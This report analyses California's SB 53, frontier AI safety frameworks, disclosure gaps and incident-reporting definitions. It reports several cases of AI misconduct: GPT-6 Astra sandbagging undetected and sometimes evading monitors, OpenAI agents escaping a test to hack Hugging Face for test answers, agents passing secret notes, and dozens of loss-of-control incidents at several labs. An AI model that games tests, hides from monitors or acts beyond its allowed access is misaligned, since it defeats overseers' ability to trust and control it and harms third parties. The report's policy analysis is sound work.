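By then OpenAI had its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and the Midas Project's next allegations concerned it. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework names four categories of risk and describes tiers from 1 to 3, but OpenAI had not published a tier in any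 category for any of these models.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for hacking. The Midas Project replied that this framework does not assess loss of control, a danger that had become far more prominent since July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

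OpenAI's framework gives the Midas Project less support than the headline suggests, because leaving the risk tiers out of a system card was probably not, in itself, a breach. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It promises to publish details of its assessments, but never expressly promises to publish a tier. Harmful manipulation, one of the four categories, has no defined tiers, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

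Two other possible breaches are harder to dismiss. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it may have skipped a step in its own procedure. If it assigned them but kept them private, it could have violated SB 53's separate duty to publish summaries of risk assessments and their results. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, so they don't know which breach to allege.

The omission hid very little about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step, a description that nearly matches the definition of Tier 3.

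OpenAI left out more by not stating a tier for loss of control. Tier 2 describes a model that performs like a human expert on long tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to push it, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Readers learn a good deal about the danger from this, but OpenAI did not say whether evading monitors "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably" for Tier 2.

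OpenAI's change log for the card lists four additions or corrections made on 22 and 29 September, after the allegations, and none adds a tier. Neither the Attorney General nor a court has publicly ruled on the Midas Project's allegations from February or September.

### How much twelve frameworks promise

Both disputes were about loose wording, which was common long before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, which are identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion,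 making 780 scores in all, with quotations and reasons for each. The scoring rated "we may consider" below "we will".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check. Most used phrases like "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development.

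A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, and at least one company had already put each of the promises behind that score in writing. But 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

The scores are a better guide to what the frameworks say than to how safe the companies are. The researchers considered only the text of each framework, so a company with good but undocumented practices scores badly. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company gets credit for a danger threshold even if it is far too high. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The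 percentages also depend on a demanding benchmark and on the researchers' judgment. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

A promise can also be precise but weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that xAI set its limit for loss of control as a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. Anyone able to run the benchmark could check whether xAI kept this promise, but a model that lied 49% of the time would meet the limit. A developer worried about legal risk can set a lenient threshold instead of using vague language.

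Two companies revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study, and both weakened some promises without a clear explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research, compared with 2020 to 2024, as its example of a dangerous acceleration. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Both revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so the duty to comply with a framework can't fully explain the changes, although the companies may have anticipated it.

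These scores predate the frameworks that companies now use to comply with the law. The study doesn't cover version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's compliance framework was available in time, but Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. Their choice is some evidence that Anthropic put less into the document enforceable under SB 53.

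### The case for letting companies write the rules

Developers know their own models best, and the tests change too quickly for a legislature to specify. In five system cards between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced, replaced or extended the tests it used to measure hacking ability. A statute that named the tests used in early 2025 would have been out of date within months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's approach on these grounds: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government verifies their claims. The report says California still has choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

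A published rule is also harder to abandon unnoticed. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had changed an early promise about ASL-4, a planned higher level of safeguards. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up copy that showed it. Today, a large developer that made a material change like this to its legal framework would have to publish the change and give a reason. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon such commitments. But this protection covers only what a developer puts in its legal framework, and Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary.

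Self-written rules can work without an expert regulator, because anyone can compare what a company promised with what it did. The Midas Project did so twice using public documents. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Under SB 53, a watchdog could present a similar failure as a breach of law. But a watchdog can't see inside the company or impose a fine, and it has little to compare if the company's promises are vague enough.

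Anthropic has since proposed stricter rules than those developers write for themselves. Under its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency with power to act. If the law defined the risks, a developer could no longer reduce its obligations by describing those risks loosely, though it could still be vague about its safeguards.

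### Whether frameworks became vaguer after January 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain two documents instead of one, and some of the additions are substantial. OpenAI's legal framework has tiers for loss of control, a risk that the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has sections on regular risk reports and external review.

OpenAI's legal document shows the clearest sign of growing vagueness. Its hacking threshold barely changed, but its promises about what to publish and what happens when a model crosses a threshold became looser. SB 53's incentives would produce this pattern, because a watchdog can check whether the company kept a promise to publish or to add safeguards, whereas a definition alone doesn't oblige the company to do anything.

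Anthropic's decision to drop its promises to pause is weaker evidence of the law's effect. The promises were in a policy that Anthropic had already declared voluntary, so SB 53 gave it little reason to remove them. Competition is a more likely explanation, since the earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals had none. Anthropic also published a long explanation of its change, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for theirs.

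So the legally binding promises probably became vaguer, at least at OpenAI, while the frameworks as a whole became longer. New York's law could partly reverse the vagueness from January 2027, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A promise of "appropriate safety mitigations" might not meet that standard. If it doesn't, a developer using one framework in both states would have to be more specific in California too.

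## What model and capability reports leave out

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires a large developer to provide seven basic facts and four summaries. These could fit on a page or two. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish far more about the dangers of their models, including some results that make them look worse. They are less open about how they build the models, and their safety results often lack the details an outsider would need to check them.

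### Five developers and the Californian list

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, including 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 7 on cyberattacks and 15 on harmful manipulation, which is roughly the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behavior in damaging ways. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so the longest of these three chapters was largely voluntary under California law. The European Code of Practice lists manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so Google had to do much of this work for the AI Office anyway, but publishing it was still mostly Google's choice.

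Google also examined whether AI is speeding up its AI research, another subject missing from SB 53's definition. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, though some parts are becoming automated.

Anthropic's reports depart further from the statute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's November system card. Besides biological threats and cyberattacks, the card covers influence campaigns, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model while it works) and the model's welfare. Mowshowitz still accuses Anthropic, in one of his headings, of gaslighting readers about a risk from autonomous models.

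These companies volunteer some unfavorable information. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily an overseer can detect misbehavior, was worse than Sol's. A brief summary could have included only the first result. In the full system card, OpenAI explains how its alignment tests relate to the model's training and warns that a model's ability to recognize a test limits what the results show.

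In August, Anthropic reported an even more awkward fact, an eleven-month gap in filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SB 53's list of summaries doesn't clearly require this disclosure. Most press coverage led with a different finding from the same report, so a company can disclose a problem in full without many people noticing.

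The evidence on Meta and xAI comes from outside graders and is too limited to show whether either company discloses only the minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Meta a D+ for information sharing and xAI a D, compared with a B+ for Anthropic and a B- each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the institute's indicators don't follow SB 53's list, so a company could get a D while complying fully.

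In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Meta and xAI were both publishing more than the seven basic facts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 covered the model's environmental footprint, safeguards and critical risks. xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses, how well it resists attack and whether its knowledge could be misused.

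| Developer | Compared with the legal minimum | Examples of what it adds | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Far above | Prompt injection, influence campaigns, model welfare | Model size, architecture, training data |
| OpenAI | Far above | Detailed alignment results, a fall in monitorability | Risk tiers under its legal framework |
| Google | Far above | Manipulation, automation of AI research | Full report came after the first partners had the model |
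| Meta | Unclear | Environmental footprint (2025) | D+ for information sharing |
| xAI | Unclear | Refusals, resistance to attack (2025) | No data on automation of AI research |

So the three leading developers disclose more than the law requires, at least about dangerous capabilities. They stay closer to the legal minimum on how they make their models. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data, or training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models did come with a lengthy system card. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose any of the four missing items, and a rival would want all of them.

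### How information goes missing

Some reports lack a result because the developer never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic prioritised biological risks and ran no tests for chemical ones, internally or externally. Readers know about that choice and can disagree with it. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute found no data on how well its models could automate AI research. xAI may have had no result or may have kept one private, a case of uncertain endowment. The gap doesn't violate SB 53, since automated research isn't one of the statute's catastrophic risks.

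Withheld results are hard to document for the same reason. OpenAI's missing risk tiers may be one case, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking does not cover, may be another. If the Pro version is the same trained model with more computing time for each answer, as some of OpenAI's earlier Pro versions were, SB 53 may not require a separate report. Pro customers would still want to know whether the extra computing time changes the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows that one document can cover two versions of a model, in this case with different levels of safeguards.

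Sometimes a company gives the result but not the method. Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in connection with three security incidents. Rep. Casar's office asked in a follow-up letter which models, period and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The answers affect the incident rate, which is tiny if all 141,006 runs are counted. If only 10,000 of the runs gave a model any real chance to cause an incident, the rate among those would be about 14 times as high.

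Developers can also publish reports after people have begun using the model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promising governments that it would publish such reports. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that it was meager. He said information might be missing because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had a new policy of keeping results private until every user had the model. Google called the model a "preview", although it had made it widely available to American college students. A spokesperson said the company would publish a more complete report once per model family.

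SB 53 leaves less room to argue that a preview needs no report. A developer "deploys" a model, and must provide a report, when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if it calls the release a preview. The exception is when the third party receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

In 2026, Google still gave partners access to a new model before publishing its full safety report. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners received Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, and the full report is dated October. The delay does not prove a violation, because a short model card on the first day would have met the legal minimum. Google DeepMind says that it summarises its results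 in model cards and gives them in full in safety reports, so it can meet the legal deadline with a card and publish the voluntary detail later.

A redaction is easier to interpret than the other forms of silence because readers can see that something was removed. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists a whole appendix only as redacted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In another report under the same policy, Anthropic says it redacts text that might increase the risk of misuse, or that might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic asks the reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

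SB 53 requires a company to explain redactions only in documents it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic wrote these risk reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so marking the cuts was probably voluntary too. The company could have left out the appendix heading and renumbered the rest.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps inside the company, however capable the model is, because it has not deployed the model. Only the state sees the summaries of the model's risks, so outsiders may not know that the model exists.

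Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a model called "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily, and it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

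Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5, which selected partners could use, scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anyone judging the company's progress from its released models would have missed that difference. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have good reasons not to release Model 2, which could be specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or likely to speed up rivals. He notes that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which he considers a long time at the current pace.

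Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a standard list for such cases. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does. Any model that carries out privileged tasks counts, even if customers can use it too. These tasks include AI research, producing training data and maintaining the developer's core systems. Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and they would put four questions first:

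- Which worrying behaviors does the developer watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- In which areas do the internal models differ from the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They want answers every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of the models changes significantly. Regular reporting suits internal models better than reporting at release, because a company can keep training and reusing a model without ever releasing it.

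Anthropic's August report covers several of these subjects. It compares Model 2 with released models and has sections on monitoring internal use, restricting what models can access, and reviewing code changes. This voluntary disclosure goes well beyond what SB 53 requires developers to publish.

Charnock and colleagues also consider why a developer might refuse to disclose this information. The share of computing power it gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and a sudden increase could push rivals to do the same. Details of how models are used could expose valuable methods. A description of the monitoring system could show attackers, or a misaligned model, how to get around it. For most of these concerns, they propose giving the public a general summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators a fuller version.

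This answer works less well when a company stays silent to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a summary can reduce the damage to a company's reputation but can't stop a regulator from finding its practices worrying. They believe that developers benefit from finding problems early, but a developer can do that and still keep the problems private. Many of their examples of successful disclosure come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish a lot. Those examples show that disclosure is feasible, but not that a more reluctant company would agree to it. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify what developers disclose, and that developers could treat any proposed list as the most they need to report.

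### How much an outsider can check

Two studies of individual claims suggest that long reports leave much unproven. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and asked whether a reader could check each one using only what the developer had released with it. Only about 13 of the claims (21%) could be checked this way. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. The sample is small, so even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%.

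In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of them well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

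Mahule's figure could be higher because the tests and documents were different. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could check the claim directly, which is a stricter test than whether it has good support. HELM also exists to publish comparable test results, so its reports may raise the average. Neither figure measures how often companies mislead, because a true claim can be impossible to check.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. Models from Meta and Google used more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen models did. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety-related content a card had, which suggests that users don't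 choose models for their fuller documentation. Counting keywords is a crude measure, though, and most of these models are probably too small for SB 53 to cover.

### Why the transparency scores disagree

The AI Transparency Atlas gives xAI about 80%, level with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute gives xAI an F overall and Anthropic a C+. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives xAI 14 points out of 100, tied for last among 13 companies.

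The Atlas measures how completely a model's public documentation covers a fixed list of topics. An automated search collects text from model cards, technical reports and blog posts, and three language models then vote on whether each topic is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety evaluations 25% of the total score and critical risks 20%. Documentation of tests for deception was worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

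The Atlas's list has no item for automated AI research or for loss of control over a model. The Future of Life Institute's complaint that xAI has no data on AI research therefore does not lower xAI's score in the Atlas. A company can also get full marks for describing a weak test in detail, even though Chaudhury might find that description impossible to verify.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. xAI got a D for information sharing and an F for current harms, governance and its approach to existential risk, three areas that have little to do with the length of its model cards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered a survey the institute designed to fill gaps in the public record. xAI did not, so its low grades may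 partly reflect what it didn't disclose rather than poor safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more about how companies build their models and what happens after release. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were least open about training data, computing power and the effects of their models in use. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose most of this information, although IBM has less to lose than a frontier developer from revealing how it trains its models.

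The two claim audits are more useful than the overall scores for assessing legal minimums, because they distinguish between making a claim and giving readers the means to check it. Only the Future of Life Institute's index compares the same companies before and after SB 53 took effect. Between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. These grades cover conduct as well as disclosure, so they can't show whether the law changed what developers disclose.

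### Summaries of training data

A separate California law, AB 2013, does require some disclosure about training data. According to a digest that CalMatters reproduces, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post documentation about the data they used for training, starting on 1 January 2026. The statute requires a "high-level summary" covering points such as the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and roughly how much there is. It sets no minimum length, so a developer could plausibly answer most of these points with a sentence each, for example by writing that the data came from public websites, licensed collections and users.

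The European rule gives developers less discretion. Providers must fill in a template from the Commission. In it, larger companies must list the top 10% of internet domains they collected content from, ranked by how much they collected from each, so a phrase like "publicly available data" isn't enough. Providers can still avoid describing how they filtered and mixed the data, which is probably the more valuable secret.

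AB 2013 lets developers comply with very short disclosures, but that doesn't prove they do. One piece of indirect evidence is that DeepLearning.AI's newsletter still listed the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed months after the law took effect. Either the writers overlooked Anthropic's documentation or it was too general to change their minds. If developers do write only a few sentences about training data while publishing a hundred pages on safety, concern about what rivals could learn explains the difference better than a general dislike of disclosure.

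### Which omissions the developers' reasons explain

Protecting trade secrets is a convincing reason to withhold a model's architecture, training methods and data mix. Leading developers keep these private even when they publish bad test results. The same reason applies to how a company divides its computing power between internal and public models, though rounding the figures or delaying their release would reduce the harm from disclosure.

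Security is a good reason to withhold a narrower set of facts. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Explaining how alignment training works in general rarely exposes a weakness, but describing the exact filters and monitors may. A developer can therefore cite security as a reason to omit the rules a monitor applies, but has a much weaker case for omitting whether it tested the monitor.

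Reports can also be late or incomplete for practical reasons. Mamirov and colleagues observe that thorough documentation needs dedicated staff and cooperation between teams that usually work apart, so companies in a hurry treat it as secondary. This could explain why a report arrives two weeks after the first partners get the model. It is a less convincing explanation when a company does not publish results it has already written down for a regulator.

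These reasons don't explain every omission. xAI could say whether it has tested its models' ability to do AI research, and doing so would not reveal a method or help an attacker. Anthropic could probably name the period and the models behind its 141,006 runs in one sentence. When a fact is this easy and safe to publish, the remaining explanations for leaving it out are oversight and fear of how it would look.

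## Incident reports and the definition of a reportable incident

Developers are most afraid of looking bad after an accident, so SB 53 makes accident reporting mandatory. How much California's Office of Emergency Services learns from the confidential reports depends on what counts as a *critical safety incident*. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into another company's computers during a test. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The state concluded that the break-in wasn't a critical safety incident.

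### Four kinds of incident

The statute, in the copy that AGORA hosts, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

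The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be very short. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, so the victim of an attack doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it.

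### How the definition narrowed in 2025

An earlier version of the bill covered much more. The table compares the definition in an Assembly committee's analysis from July 2025 with the one that became law.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same, but more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
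| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Any deception to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The lower casualty figure slightly broadened the law, but the other changes all narrowed it. The committee's September analysis lists those changes among several concessions to the bill's opponents, and describes the change as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

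Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had described critical safety incidents more broadly. In a 2025 hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he gave loss of control over a model and major cyberattacks as examples, without saying that someone had to be injured.

One advantage of a harm threshold is that an injury is easier to establish than an increased risk, so developers and the state will argue less about what qualifies. Without the threshold, a small office could also receive more reports of minor malfunctions than it can handle. Ziosi lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make, but also urges the state to ensure that enough of it reaches the government.

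### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. Both set a deadline of 72 hours, which in New York starts when there is good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. This faster deadline doesn't apply to events outside the definition.

New York's legislature passed a wider definition in 2025, which the amendment of March 2026 replaced. The 2025 definition covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, used a similar test. Both texts would have required developers to report some near misses.

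The European Union's AI Act also starts from harm, but includes more kinds. A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for its signatories, which run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

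- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for the other harms

The Code's five-day deadline can apply even if nobody is injured, so on its face the Code fits an attack like the one in July far better than the American laws do. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so one could dispute whether it covers a test that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't.

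The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, contains a similar exemption. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding from monitoring, or a loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran cited the July attack as a reason for the bill, yet OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in a structured test. The draft dates from 13 July, before the attack became public, which may explain why the exemption could cover it.

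### The attack on Hugging Face

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data.

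Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the attack began on 9 July and that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until the victim, Hugging Face, went public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face had also told law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

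OpenAI says it discovered suspicious internal activity on 19 July. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and made an announcement the next day. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI first read the public notice and then traced the attack to its own agents.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). None of these events triggered SB 53's rules. California said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

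Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth category is a closer call. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not have applied, because the agents were being tested on their hacking ability. One could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by leaving their test environment unnoticed, and that an uncontrolled cyberattack shows an increased risk of a catastrophic one. The state evidently didn't read the law that way, and the terms "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" are vague enough to support its reading.

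The July 2025 version would probably have covered the attack, because it included losses of control that damaged property rights. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating and repairing an intrusion into its systems. So the amendment that removed property damage probably determined whether the attack was covered.

### Why the companies spoke

The order of events is well documented, but the companies' motives have to be inferred. By 20 July, OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The victim had announced the attack, knew that AI agents were behind it and had called in the authorities. Few companies had models capable of such an attack, so investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually, and OpenAI would have looked much worse if it had stayed silent until then.

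OpenAI may also have thought it owed Hugging Face and the public an explanation. Either motive would have led to the same announcement, so the announcement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if no outsider had noticed anything.

OpenAI's announcement was probably the main pressure on Anthropic and Meta to disclose. After OpenAI admitted an escape, regulators and journalists had a reason to ask the other leading developers about theirs, and silence would have looked more suspicious. Disclosure was also less damaging once a rival had admitted something more alarming. Or Anthropic and Meta may have looked for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in connection with three incidents fits this explanation, though it doesn't rule out the others.

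Better evidence comes from events that no victim had announced. California alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures are right, the company published about a third. The rest may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have, or OpenAI may have thought it could keep them private. The totals don't show which, but they suggest that the July announcement was not typical of how OpenAI handled losses of control.

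### OpenAI's proposed amendments

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted far more detail than OpenAI's first announcement had given so that others could learn from the event. OpenAI gave more detail at a security conference in August and published a technical report on 26 August.

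Five days before that report, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin quotes wording under which an incident would be conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

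The word "could" in OpenAI's definition matters more than the extension to models in training. SB 53 already allows for incidents inside a company, since its form includes a question about internal use. The attack fell outside the law mainly because it hurt nobody physically, and OpenAI's definition would not require physical injury. But the definition would still exclude a takeover of OpenAI's own systems by agents that didn't threaten an outsider, and a theft of model weights by human hackers.

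The request could also help OpenAI against its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports technology executive Darren Kimura's view that smaller competitors may lack the resources to absorb the cost. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had to pay for them anyway, so a law requiring every company to do the same would add relatively little to its costs. This is a reason to check the proposal's details, such as whether the duty to monitor should grow with a company's size, but a weak argument against reporting the attacks.

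### Whether the lawsuit will make companies say less

Disclosing the intrusion brought OpenAI considerable legal trouble. In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered the company in a letter to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena on September 30. Duball adds in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers seemed likely to escalate.

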